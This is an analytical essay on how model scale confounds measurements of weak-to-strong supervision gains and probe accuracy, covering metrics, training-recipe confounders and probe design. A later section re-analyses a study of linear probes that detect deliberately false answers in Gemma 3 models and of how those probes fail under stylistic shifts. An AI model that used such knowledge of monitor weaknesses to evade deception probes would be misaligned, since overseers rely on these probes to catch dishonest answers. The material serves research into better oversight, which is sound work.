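*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows that switching from accuracy to the log-probability of the right answer does more than replace a coarse scale with a finer one. The study measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute, across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

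The calculation starts with the log-probability that the model assigns to the right answer among everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. Converting it to an ordinary probability is a monotone rescaling, so it leaves rank correlations unchanged. Dividing that probability by the total probability of all the listed options reduced the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 to about 40%. The share was about as low for the Brier score and lower for accuracy.

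The correlations fall because the division makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong options, which also change with scale. Suppose supervision raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4%, while a wrong option's probability rises from 1% to 5%. The log-probability of the right answer has improved by 0.69, but the model now picks the wrong option.

Accuracy and log-probability can also rank models differently when averaged over questions. On two questions with two options each, model A gives the right answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, and model B gives them 45% and 45%. A gets one question right and B gets neither, but B has the better average log-probability (−0.80 against −1.20) because log-probability heavily penalises A's confident wrong answer.

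A crossover in accuracy can disappear when the metric is log-probability, although no rescaling of accuracy could remove it. Suppose a large model assigns 99% to its preferred option on every two-option question and is right 90% of the time. Training on a weak supervisor's labels lowers both figures to 88%. Its accuracy falls by 2 points, but its average log-probability improves from −0.47 to −0.37. If the same supervision improves a small model on both metrics, the study has a crossover in accuracy but not in log-probability. The two metrics measure different things, so a paper that reports only one should explain the choice.

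### Gains in AUROC

Rescaling a probe's scores doesn't change its AUROC, but which of two AUROC gains is larger still depends on whether we compare absolute increases or relative reductions in error. An increase from 0.90 to 0.95 is larger in absolute terms than one from 0.99 to 0.999, but it only halves the share of wrongly ordered pairs, while the increase to 0.999 reduces it by a factor of ten.

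Loftus mentions one way around the problem, which is to convert the observed score into the underlying quantity with an explicit model. For detection tasks, psychologists use the signal separation d′, the distance between the average score of the positive examples and that of the negative ones, in standard deviations. If both groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), so d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

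Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The table also applies this model to a probe used as an alarm, with a threshold at which 1% or 0.1% of negative examples trigger it.

| AUROC | Signal separation d′ | Positives caught at 1% false alarms | Positives caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 83% | 58% |
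| 0.999 | 4.37 | 98% | 90% |

Suppose a text-only baseline has an AUROC of 0.90 on a small model's answers and a probe has 0.95, while on a large model's answers the baseline has 0.99 and the probe 0.999. From the small model to the large one, the probe's margin over the baseline falls from 0.05 to 0.009 in AUROC but more than doubles in signal separation, from 0.51 to 1.08. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the number of additional positives the probe catches falls from 20 per hundred to 15, but at 0.1% it rises from 12 to 32, so the choice of false-alarm rate alone can determine whether the probe's advantage appears to shrink.

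When AUROC is close to 1, converting it to d′ relies heavily on the bell-curve assumption, because the result depends on a few examples in the tails. The conversion is also sensitive to labelling errors. In a test set with 100 positive examples, replacing one of them with a mislabelled negative would typically lower an AUROC of 0.999 to about 0.994. That lowers d′ from 4.37 to 3.55, a bigger change than when AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.95. Measuring a trend in d′ when AUROC is near 1 therefore requires a large and carefully labelled test set.

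### Choosing a metric for the decision

A company that pays the same price for every mistake should measure the gain in percentage points. On 100,000 questions, the supervision in the opening example prevents 10,000 mistakes by the small model and 5,000 by the large one. If the labels cost the same for both models, they are worth half as much to the company when used on the large one, despite its better result in log-odds.

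The share of errors removed is more relevant when a task has many steps and a single failure ends it. If each step succeeds independently with a probability equal to the model's accuracy, supervision extends the average run, counting the step that fails, from 2.5 steps to 3.3 for the small model and from 10 to 20 for the large one. Supervision is therefore much more valuable at the larger scale for someone who wants models to carry out long tasks unaided. Someone using a probe as an alarm should choose the tolerable rate of false alarms in advance and compare how many positives the probes catch at that rate.

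Smooth metrics are easier to extrapolate, but forecasts based on them may not predict the scores that matter. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, reports seeing no substantial evidence that smooth metrics can predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. Wu and Lo later tried to do so by extrapolating easy and hard questions separately and converting the result to accuracy. Their forecasts predicted the sharp rise better than a standard method did. But they located the rise by eye before deciding which models to fit, and chose curve shapes to match patterns they had already seen, so this is a weaker test than a forecast made in advance. Measuring accuracy directly is safer when a decision depends on the number of right answers.

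A researcher asking whether weak labels bring out less of what larger models know has no such practical outcome to guide the choice of metric. Log-odds are a reasonable default, and an item response model is better if answers to individual questions are available. Both assume a particular link between ability and accuracy, so the conclusion is more convincing if it doesn't depend on that assumption.

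If the larger model scores higher both with and without supervision, it is enough to check the share of errors removed, because a decline in that share guarantees a decline in log-odds and in percentage points. Suppose the large model in the opening example had improved from 90% to 92% instead of 95%. The gain would then be smaller for the large model than for the small one on all three usual measures: 20% of errors removed instead of 25%, 0.25 instead of 0.44 in log-odds, and 2 percentage points instead of 10. A strange enough rescaling could still remove that decline.

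## What else changes when a model gets bigger?

A decline that holds on every reasonable metric may still not be caused by size. Developers rarely release models that differ only in their number of parameters. The training recipe usually changes too: the amount and kind of text, whether the model was distilled from a larger one, the training after pretraining, and how researchers fine-tuned the model for their experiment. If the recipe changes along with size and also affects the gain from supervision, it is a confounder, and a plot of gain against size can't separate its effect from the effect of size.

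### Two flat families and a falling line

Suppose an older family of models gains 10 points from supervision at both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a newer family gains 4 points at both 14 billion and 70 billion. The gain doesn't change with size within either family, but a straight line fitted to all four results falls by 3.7 points for each tenfold increase in size and accounts for about two-thirds of the variation.

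Adding a term for model family to the regression brings the slope to zero. Size could still matter, because the two families don't overlap in size, and growing from 7 to 14 billion parameters could itself reduce the gain. Testing this would require a 14-billion-parameter model from the older family or a 7-billion-parameter model from the newer one.

Pooling families can also hide a decline within each family. If, at the same four sizes, the gain falls from 4 points to 2 in the older family and from 8 to 4 in the newer one, the pooled line rises by about half a point per tenfold increase in model size.

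### What varies inside a model family

Comparing models within one family removes only some of these differences. The number of training tokens per parameter, for example, still varies. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each of five families. The token counts come from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), Wei and colleagues, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), and *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data.

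| Family | Smaller model (parameters, tokens) | Larger model (parameters, tokens) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million, 300 billion | 12 billion, 300 billion | 4,300 to 25 |
| LaMDA | 8.6 billion, 132 billion | 137 billion, 674 billion | 15 to 5 |
| Llama 3 | 1 billion, 9 trillion | 8 billion, 15 trillion | 9,000 to 1,900 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion, 2 trillion | 27 billion, 14 trillion | 2,000 to 520 |
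| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion, 36 trillion | 8 billion, 36 trillion | 21,000 to 4,500 |

In every row, the larger model was trained on less text for its size. This could reduce its gain from weak labels, as Yao, Wang and colleagues' tests on early pretraining snapshots suggest. But accuracy levelled off later in pretraining, so the difference probably matters less when both models were trained on trillions of tokens.

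Distillation can also vary with size. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), Google trained the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters to reproduce the predictions of the 27-billion one. If a researcher used the 2-billion model as a weak supervisor for the 27-billion model, the supervisor would already have been trained on its student's predictions. Gemma 3 also used distillation in pretraining. Its sizes differ in the input they accept too, since all but the smallest can take images, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026).

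Outsiders have to guess how some newer model families were trained. *Limite 1B* (2026) estimates the training compute of Qwen3.5 by assuming it used the 36 trillion tokens reported for Qwen3, and warns that the training stages it counts differ from model to model.

### Practice on the test task

A newer model may gain less from supervision because its pretraining already included similar material. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from training on the test questions themselves. A developer might mix instructions or question-and-answer templates into the pretraining text, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores.

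"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It separates models trained before November 2023 from those trained after, because around then technical reports began to mention training on the test task, which means using knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. The paper's regression predicts accuracy from the logarithm of pretraining compute, plus a constant for newer models. At equal compute, newer models scored 7.3 points higher on the MMLU exam questions and 19.1 points higher on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

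The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After three epochs (passes through the data), the newer models' lead was half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. So the older models must have gained about 7 points more on MMLU and 19 more on GSM8K than newer models with the same compute. A study that compared old small models with new large ones could therefore find that gains from fine-tuning shrank by that much, even if scale had no effect.

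The pretraining data of most newer models aren't public, so whether they were trained on the test task can only be inferred. Two further experiments support this inference. Fine-tuning copies of older models on the task data for one epoch gave them a lead of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K over the originals, similar to the newer models' lead. Then fine-tuning both the copies and the originals reduced the lead to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

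The other experiment changed the format of the ARC Challenge science questions. When the researchers scored each model by which answer it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, newer models beat older ones by 0.1 points. When the prompt listed the options and the model had to pick one, the newer models' lead was 12 points. The newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests without knowing more science.

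If a larger model already knows the task format, this can distort a study of weak supervision, and how much depends on the baseline. The gain over the same model without task training includes learning the format, which even wrong labels can teach, so it will be smaller for a model that already knows the format. The gain over the weak supervisor is less affected, because the student has been trained on the task before it is scored.

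But a small set of labels may not even out the differences. Among the older models, MMLU scores started to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining compute with no task examples, 5.6 × 10²¹ with 6,400 examples, and 5.6 × 10²⁰ with 64,000. Two students trained on a few thousand weak labels could still differ mainly in how much practice they'd had beforehand.

### A smaller model that beats a larger one

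Differences between model families can be large enough that a smaller model outperforms a larger one. In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) tested 20 models on 100 questions about Korean dates and zodiac signs. Qwen2.5-14B answered 8 correctly, while EXAONE3.5-32B, which is more than twice the size, answered 1. The Qwen model was trained on three times as many tokens, and they conclude from this that training compute matters more than size.

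The numbers don't support compute as the explanation. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model with 14/32 of another's parameters and three times its tokens used only about 1.3 times as much compute. Qwen2.5-32B used 2.3 times as much compute as Qwen2.5-14B and also answered 8 questions correctly. The paper puts the threshold for success at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, but its formula gives only about 1.5 × 10²⁴ for the 14-billion-parameter model.

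The two families also differ in their data, with EXAONE trained on half Korean and half English text and Qwen on many languages. On the zodiac questions, the EXAONE model was ahead for the first four steps and fell behind on the last three. That pattern would fit a model that knew more about Korea but was worse at the reasoning that followed. The study is good evidence that parameter count is a poor guide across families, but it can't show that tokens made the difference.

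### Weak-strong pairs from different families

The same problem affects weak-to-strong experiments that take their models from several families. Guo and Yang used Llama 2 7B, which scored 40.4% on MMLU, to supervise three students. The table gives the students' MMLU results for plain fine-tuning, in order of student size.

| Student | Student's score | Strong ceiling | Gain over supervisor (points) | PGR |
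|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.9% | 59.4% | 10.5 | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.8% | 60.9% | 4.4 | 22% |
| Llama 2 13B | 44.4% | 50.9% | 4.0 | 39% |

The gain falls steadily as parameters increase. But Llama 2 13B, the largest student, has the lowest ceiling, so it is the least capable by this test. Ordered from lowest ceiling to highest, the gains are 4.0, 10.5 and 4.4 points, which show no trend. On the HellaSwag commonsense test, the gains in order of size are 4.1, −1.5 and 1.1 points, so the apparent decline with size is specific to one benchmark.

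The model with fewer parameters may not be the weaker one. When Guo and Yang used Mistral 7B to supervise Llama 3 8B, the supervisor outscored the ceiling on two of four tasks. Model family also affects how similar the two models' errors are. In the theory by Dong, Li and colleagues, a student recovers less of the gap when it shares more features with its supervisor. Models from the same family probably share more features, so gap recovery could decline in a study that switched from mixed-family to same-family pairs as its models grew.

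### Uneven fine-tuning in the founding study

Burns and colleagues used only base models from the GPT-4 family in their language-model experiments, which avoided cross-family comparisons. Their plots show compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how tokens per parameter changed with size. They describe the fine-tuning in more detail, and it varied.

Consider the added confidence term, which helped the largest students most. With this term, the student trains towards a blend of the weak label and its own answer:

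target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer is converted to 1 or 0, with the cut-off set so that half of each batch becomes 1. The weight α on this answer rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. If the student's answer is 1 and the supervisor's label is 0, the training target equals α, so a weight of 0.5 favours neither answer, while 0.75 favours the student's.

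The largest students were therefore better protected from their supervisor's mistakes. Part of their extra improvement may come from that setting rather than their size. Training every student once with each weight would show how much.

Burns and colleagues tuned their methods only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 language datasets. Excluding the largest model was a sensible precaution against choosing settings that happened to inflate its results, but the settings may suit smaller models better as a result.

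Training length differed between the three kinds of task, as did early stopping, which ends training when a check on held-out examples stops improving.

| Task | Epochs | Early stopping | PGR as students grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | 2 | yes, checked against weak labels | rises |
| Chess puzzles | 5 | no | falls |
| Reward modeling | 1 | no | roughly flat |

Within a task, every student had the same maximum number of epochs, but the same length of training can affect students differently. Students close in size to their supervisor typically kept improving throughout training. On reward modeling, students much larger than their supervisor often improved at first, then got worse well before the end of the single epoch as they learned to reproduce the supervisor's errors.

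When all students share one supervisor, training them for the same time penalises the largest students most. In an invented example, the supervisor scores 60%. A small student improves until the end of training and reaches 64% against a ceiling of 70%, for a PGR of 40%. A large student also reaches a PGR of 40% after a third of an epoch, with a score of 68% against a ceiling of 80%. By the end of training, its score has dropped to 65% and its PGR to 25%. The large student's PGR ends up lower than the small one's only because both were trained for the same time.

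To measure this loss, Burns and colleagues picked the best stopping point using the true labels. On reward modeling, PGR rose by about 5 percentage points. On the language tasks, it was about 15 points higher than at the end of training and 10 points higher than with early stopping on weak labels, which they used for their main results. These figures are probably a little too high, because they are based on the best of many noisy scores.

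For student models much larger than their supervisor on language tasks, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training added about 15 points without the confidence term and 5 with it. Better stopping would therefore probably make the rise in PGR on these tasks steeper. On reward modeling, the extra round of training on conversation text, combined with true-label stopping, made results competitive with the other tasks, so the poor results there were partly due to the training recipe.

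### Could training length explain the chess decline?

Chess had the longest training and no early stopping, and the early-stopping analysis covers only the other two task types. There is some indirect evidence that training length mattered, because some large students with much weaker supervisors ended up worse at chess than the same models without fine-tuning. Accuracy without fine-tuning also rises with model size, so a better stopping rule would make at least some of the flat accuracy curves slope upwards.

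Other results suggest that training length is not the whole explanation. If long training mainly taught large students to copy their supervisor, they should agree with it more than small students do, but agreement fell as students grew, on chess as on the other tasks. When Burns and colleagues trained a chain of models of increasing size, accuracy kept rising with the same five epochs per model. Five epochs evidently did less harm when the labels came from a slightly weaker model than when they came from a much weaker one.

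Stopping training at a better point added 15 points to PGR for the largest students on the language tasks. The same gain on chess would account for less than half of the difference in PGR between the smallest supervisors and those close to the student in size. This comparison is rough, because the language students trained for two epochs and the chess students for five.

Training length can't explain all the differences between tasks, since reward modeling had the fewest epochs and the lowest PGR. Chess also required the student to write out a move, and its weak labels were single moves, while the other tasks used the supervisor's probabilities. The opposite trends are unlikely to come from different base models, since all three tasks used the same family. The study leaves open whether chess PGR would still fall with model size after one epoch, or with a stopping rule tuned for each student.

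### Models built for comparison

The Pythia models come closest to differing only in size. Biderman and colleagues trained eight sizes on the same text in the same order, with the same batch size, and saved 154 snapshots of each. The models still differ in two other ways. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, falls from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the two largest. The number of training tokens per parameter also falls by a factor of about 170 from the smallest model to the largest.

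The snapshots allow a partial correction. A researcher could compare the 1.4-billion-parameter model after 35 billion tokens with the finished 12-billion-parameter model, because both had been trained on 25 tokens per parameter. The match is imperfect because the smaller model was partway through its planned training.

An effect of model size can also depend on when in training researchers measure it. In the larger Pythia models, accuracy on a task began to depend on how often the relevant terms appeared in the training text only after 45% of training. Models with fewer than 2.8 billion parameters largely lacked this relationship. Earlier snapshots would not have shown this difference between sizes.

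The definition of size affects the slope. The smallest Pythia model has 70 million parameters, but only 19 million of them lie outside the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. The largest model is about 170 times as big as the smallest by total parameters and 600 times as big without those tables. Biderman and colleagues recommend excluding the tables. Counting them makes the same decline from smallest to largest look about a quarter steeper per tenfold increase in size.

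Pythia's drawback is that its models aren't very capable. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that all of them scored at chance on MMLU before task training, so a floor effect would hide any trend in those scores. After task training, their scores rose with compute much as those of the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families did.

Researchers who need more capable models can choose released ones that differ in as few ways as possible. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) did this when training models to describe the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 70B differs from that model mainly in size, Llama 3 8B in the later part of its pretraining, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in its post-training. Qwen3 8B differs in architecture and training text.

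A study of weak supervision could use the same five models as students. If the gain varied as much among the 8-billion-parameter models as between the two sizes of Llama 3.1, there would be little reason to attribute the gap between the two sizes to size itself. The Instruct model would be especially useful in a study of probes, because probe scores can depend on how well a model follows instructions.

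### Is the recipe part of scale?

Someone could object that a study that varies only parameter count has no practical importance, because developers never scale parameters alone. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) supports this view. It estimates, by one of its methods, that the best use of compute is to train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 20 billion tokens and a 67-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion, or 20 to 25 tokens per parameter. A study that holds tokens constant, as Pythia does, therefore compares small models that are heavily trained for their size with large ones that are lightly trained.

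The objection is right for claims about models as developers build them. If the gain from weak supervision fell with each new flagship model from one company, a team preparing to supervise the next model should expect a smaller gain, whatever the cause. That forecast depends on the recipe continuing to change in the same way.

This is not enough to show that size itself causes the decline. In the example with two flat families, a team that switched from the 70-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion one would not recover the lost gain, because both models have the same recipe.

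Models of the same size can also be trained differently. Qwen3 1.7B was trained on about a thousand times as many tokens per parameter as the compute-optimal estimate recommends. Small models are cheap to run, so a developer may have good reason to train them for that much longer. Scale within the Qwen3 family is therefore a different variable from scale along the compute-optimal path, and a gain could shrink with one and grow with the other.

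If gains from supervision or probes shrink because newer models have already practised multiple-choice questions, the decline is weak evidence about how well humans could supervise superhuman models on tasks that no developer has prepared them for.

The experimenter chooses the number of epochs and the weight on a confidence term, so they aren't part of a model's scale. They can still reasonably vary with size if researchers tune them separately for each size, with equal effort. The claim would then be about the largest gain the researchers could achieve at each size.

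## When does a probe trend reflect the probe and not the model?

Researchers train a new probe for every model, so a plot of probe scores against model size compares probes as well as models. Larger models have more activations in each layer and more layers to choose from, and probe training settings that work for one model size may not work for another. These differences can make probe scores fall or rise even when the models encode the information equally well.

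### Wider activations, same number of examples

A linear probe has one weight for each activation, plus a constant. Kumar (2026) trained linear probes to detect deliberately false answers by four Gemma 3 models (*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a single-author preprint). The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, has 1,152 activations per layer, and the largest, with 27 billion, has 5,376. Kumar trained each probe on about 1,200 answers. A linear classifier can usually fit even random labels perfectly when it has fewer than about two training examples per weight. Probes for all four models fall below that limit, so a perfect fit to the training answers would not be evidence that a probe can detect false answers, and only scores on new examples are informative.

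Extra activations can lower those scores. Suppose a probe's weights are the differences between the average activations of the two classes, and that every activation has independent noise of the same size. If the classes are really s standard deviations apart, the separation that the probe achieves on new examples is about

s² / √(s² + 4d/n)

where d is the number of activations and n the number of training examples. The term 4d/n comes from errors in the weights, which add up across activations. In the table, s is 2 at both widths, so a perfect probe would have an AUROC of 0.92 on either model.

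| Training examples | AUROC with 1,152 activations | AUROC with 5,376 activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 12,000 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 120,000 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

With 1,200 examples, the probe's AUROC drops by 0.11 even though both models contain the same information. Greater width can also raise AUROC. If the extra activations carried as much signal as the original ones, s² would grow in proportion to d, and AUROC with 1,200 examples would rise from 0.84 to 0.99. The formula can't predict the size of the effect in a particular model, because real activations don't have equal and independent noise. A better test is to train probes on increasing numbers of examples. If the larger model's score is still rising when all the examples are used, its probe has too little data.

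Limiting every probe to the same number of dimensions makes the probes more comparable, but the number chosen can change the trend. Kumar also trained probes on only the top few principal components, the directions in which a model's activations vary most.

| Dimensions used | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
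| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

From 4 billion parameters to 27 billion, AUROC falls by 0.144 when the probe uses three dimensions and rises by 0.009 when it uses five. The directions with the most variance don't necessarily separate true answers from false ones, and the directions that do may rank higher in one model than in another.

### More layers to choose from

Researchers often probe every layer and report the best one. The four Gemma models have 26, 34, 48 and 62 layers, so the largest has the most chances to get a high score by luck. Suppose every layer has a true AUROC of 0.80, and the test set has 200 examples of each class. Each measured score then has a standard error of about 0.022. If the errors were independent, the highest of 26 scores would average 0.844 and the highest of 62 would average 0.852.

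Picking the best layer inflates both scores by about 0.05, but it adds less than 0.01 to the difference between them. The true effect is probably even smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and so similar errors. With only 20 test examples per class, the extra layers would add about 0.025. Choosing the layer on one set of examples and scoring it on another removes the inflation at every model size.

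A larger problem is that the chosen layers may not be comparable. Layer 22 is 85% of the way through the smallest Gemma model and 35% of the way through the largest. Using the same relative depth is more sensible, but models don't necessarily process the same information at the same relative depth. Taking each model's best layer avoids this assumption, provided the scores are enough to identify one. In Kumar's study they weren't, because every layer beyond 30% of a model's depth had an AUROC above 0.996. When Kumar resampled the data, the 95% interval for the largest model's best layer ran from layer 9 to layer 61.

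### One penalty at different widths

Most probes have a penalty on large weights, which discourages them from fitting noise. Training minimises

prediction loss + λ × (sum of squared weights)

and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The same λ can restrain one model's probe more than another's. If a model's activations are twice as large, weights half the size give the same scores, and the penalty falls to a quarter. Rescaling each activation to the same spread corrects for this but not for width. If four times as many activations carry the same signal, each weight can be a quarter as large, so the sum of squared weights is again a quarter of what it was.

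A wider model's probe may therefore be freer to fit noise under a fixed λ, which could look like a decline with size. A λ that suits the wide model could be too strict for the narrow one, which could look like an improvement. (Multiplying all the weights by the same number wouldn't affect AUROC, but a stronger penalty also changes their relative sizes.)

Published recipes often fix these settings for one model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces an earlier deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B with λ = 10 and activations from layer 22, and gets an AUROC of 0.963. This is a good check of the code, but neither setting has an obvious equivalent in a model of another size. Kumar instead chose the penalty separately for each model and layer by cross-validation, which trains on part of the training data and tests on the rest. This approach is better,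 although it can do little to distinguish between settings when nearly every one gives a score close to 1.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe had to identify each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

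| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second is much better at memorising, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and made the probe more selective. Using fewer training examples also improved selectivity, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't do so consistently.

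Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their ranking. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer relied more on word identity, which is easier to read there. Comparisons of model sizes could have the same problem. If word identity were harder to read in larger models, a probe that relied on it would score lower on them, even if they represented parts of speech just as well.

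Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, can change just because control accuracy changes. Between ELMo's two layers, real accuracy fell by 0.6 points and control accuracy fell by 6.0, so the control task accounts for all of the rise in selectivity. Selectivity could also fall as models get larger. If real accuracy rose from 95% to 97% while control accuracy rose from 65% to 80%, selectivity would drop from 30 points to 17, but the larger model might only have made individual words easier to identify.

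Later papers criticised the control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble natural language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random tags measure only the probe's ability. Its own prompt-based method scored 74.5% on the control task, 19.8 points below its score on real tags. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other evidence that it was the most selective.

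Researchers still use control tasks, and some now design them around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it solve a task when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position.

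One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so position stays as informative as before. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Running a similar control at each model size could show whether a trend comes from a known shortcut, but it wouldn't detect shortcuts nobody had thought of.

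### Counting the effort a probe needs

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for this. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a label predicted with 50% probability takes 1 bit and one predicted with 90% probability takes about 0.15. The description length is the total number of bits needed to send all the labels and the probe itself.

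The online version of this measure avoids sending the probe. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any predictions, and the sender and receiver each train the same probe on it. They use that probe to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the receiver has every label. A probe that learns quickly makes good predictions early, so the labels take fewer bits in total.

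In an invented example with 1,000 yes-or-no labels, the first 100 take 1 bit each to encode for both a small and a large model. For the small model, the next 300 take 0.3 bits each and the last 600 take 0.2, so all 1,000 labels take 310 bits. For the large model, the next 300 take 0.7 bits each and the last 600 also take 0.2, so the total is 430 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the large model's probe needs more examples to get there.

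Voita and Titov tested description length on the same tagging task. At ELMo's embedding layer, which represents words without their context, their probe was right on 93.7% of real tags and 96.3% of random ones. Sending the real tags took 163 kilobits and sending the random ones took 267, in a version of the measure that directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in 8 of 10 probe settings, but description length was always shorter for the real ones. Description length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds.

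I don't think the accuracy figures are mistaken, since a word's identity completely determines its random tag but not its part of speech. Description length also shows that the random tags are harder to learn. Its two versions mostly agree, but in a test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing, one gave a shorter code for ELMo's trained second layer than for a randomly initialised one (55 kilobits against 65), while the other gave a slightly longer code (56.8 against 54.3).

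Description length also doesn't remove the effect of width. In the example with equal information at two widths, the wider model's probe needs more examples to reach the same score, so it would have a longer code. The longer code fairly measures how hard the information is to extract with that kind of probe, but it doesn't show that the wider model encodes less.

### An apparent decline in Gemma 3

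Kumar's main dataset has 1,000 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to give a false answer. The probes used the activations at the last token of each answer. Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best layer, because probes there might just detect the instruction.

Clean scores were nearly perfect at every model size, too close to the maximum to show a trend. Kumar then applied the same probes to answers written in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a five-year-old child and a robot. The probes were trained only on plain answers, so this tests distribution shift, not deliberate evasion by the models.

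| Model | Layer probed | Relative depth | Clean AUROC | Mean AUROC across eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 8 of 26 | 31% | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 33 of 34 | 97% | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 23 of 48 | 48% | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 27 of 62 | 44% | 1.000 | 0.485 |

The probes' scores rise as models grow from 1 to 4 billion parameters, then fall to chance in larger models. Kumar attributes the fall to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues that the probes learned from plain answers. But the best-scoring model, at 4 billion parameters, is also the only one that Kumar probed near its final layer, so probe depth varies along with model size.

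Kumar next trained probes on plain answers plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. Mean AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that the decline was "entirely a training-distribution artifact." That explanation is doubtful because the second experiment also included probes trained only on plain answers, and they did far better than in the first experiment. The table gives the means for the same four unseen styles.

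| Experiment and training data | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, plain answers | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, plain answers | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, plain answers and four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The decline had disappeared before Kumar added varied styles to the training data. For the largest model, the score rose by 0.436 between the two experiments with plain training data, and the varied styles added only 0.062. The varied data helped both models equally, so it can't explain why the larger one had done so much worse.

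Kumar reports that the second experiment used layer 34 of the largest model instead of layer 27, which may explain much of the decline. The result would have to be very sensitive to layer choice, though, since the two layers are only seven apart and both separate plain answers almost perfectly.

The paper reports no change of layer for the 4-billion-parameter model, yet that model's score also rose, from 0.778 to 0.916. Its score on the robotic style rose from 0.542 to 0.993. Something other than the layer may have changed between the two experiments.

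A similar discrepancy appears in Kumar's tests of whether a probe trained on one kind of deception detects another. A follow-up analysis meant to replicate these tests at the original layers gives mean AUROCs of 0.711 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.602 for the 27-billion one, but the entries in the original table average 0.575 and 0.418. These unexplained differences of 0.14 and 0.18 are large compared with the drop of 0.274 between the 4-billion and 27-billion models in the first style experiment.

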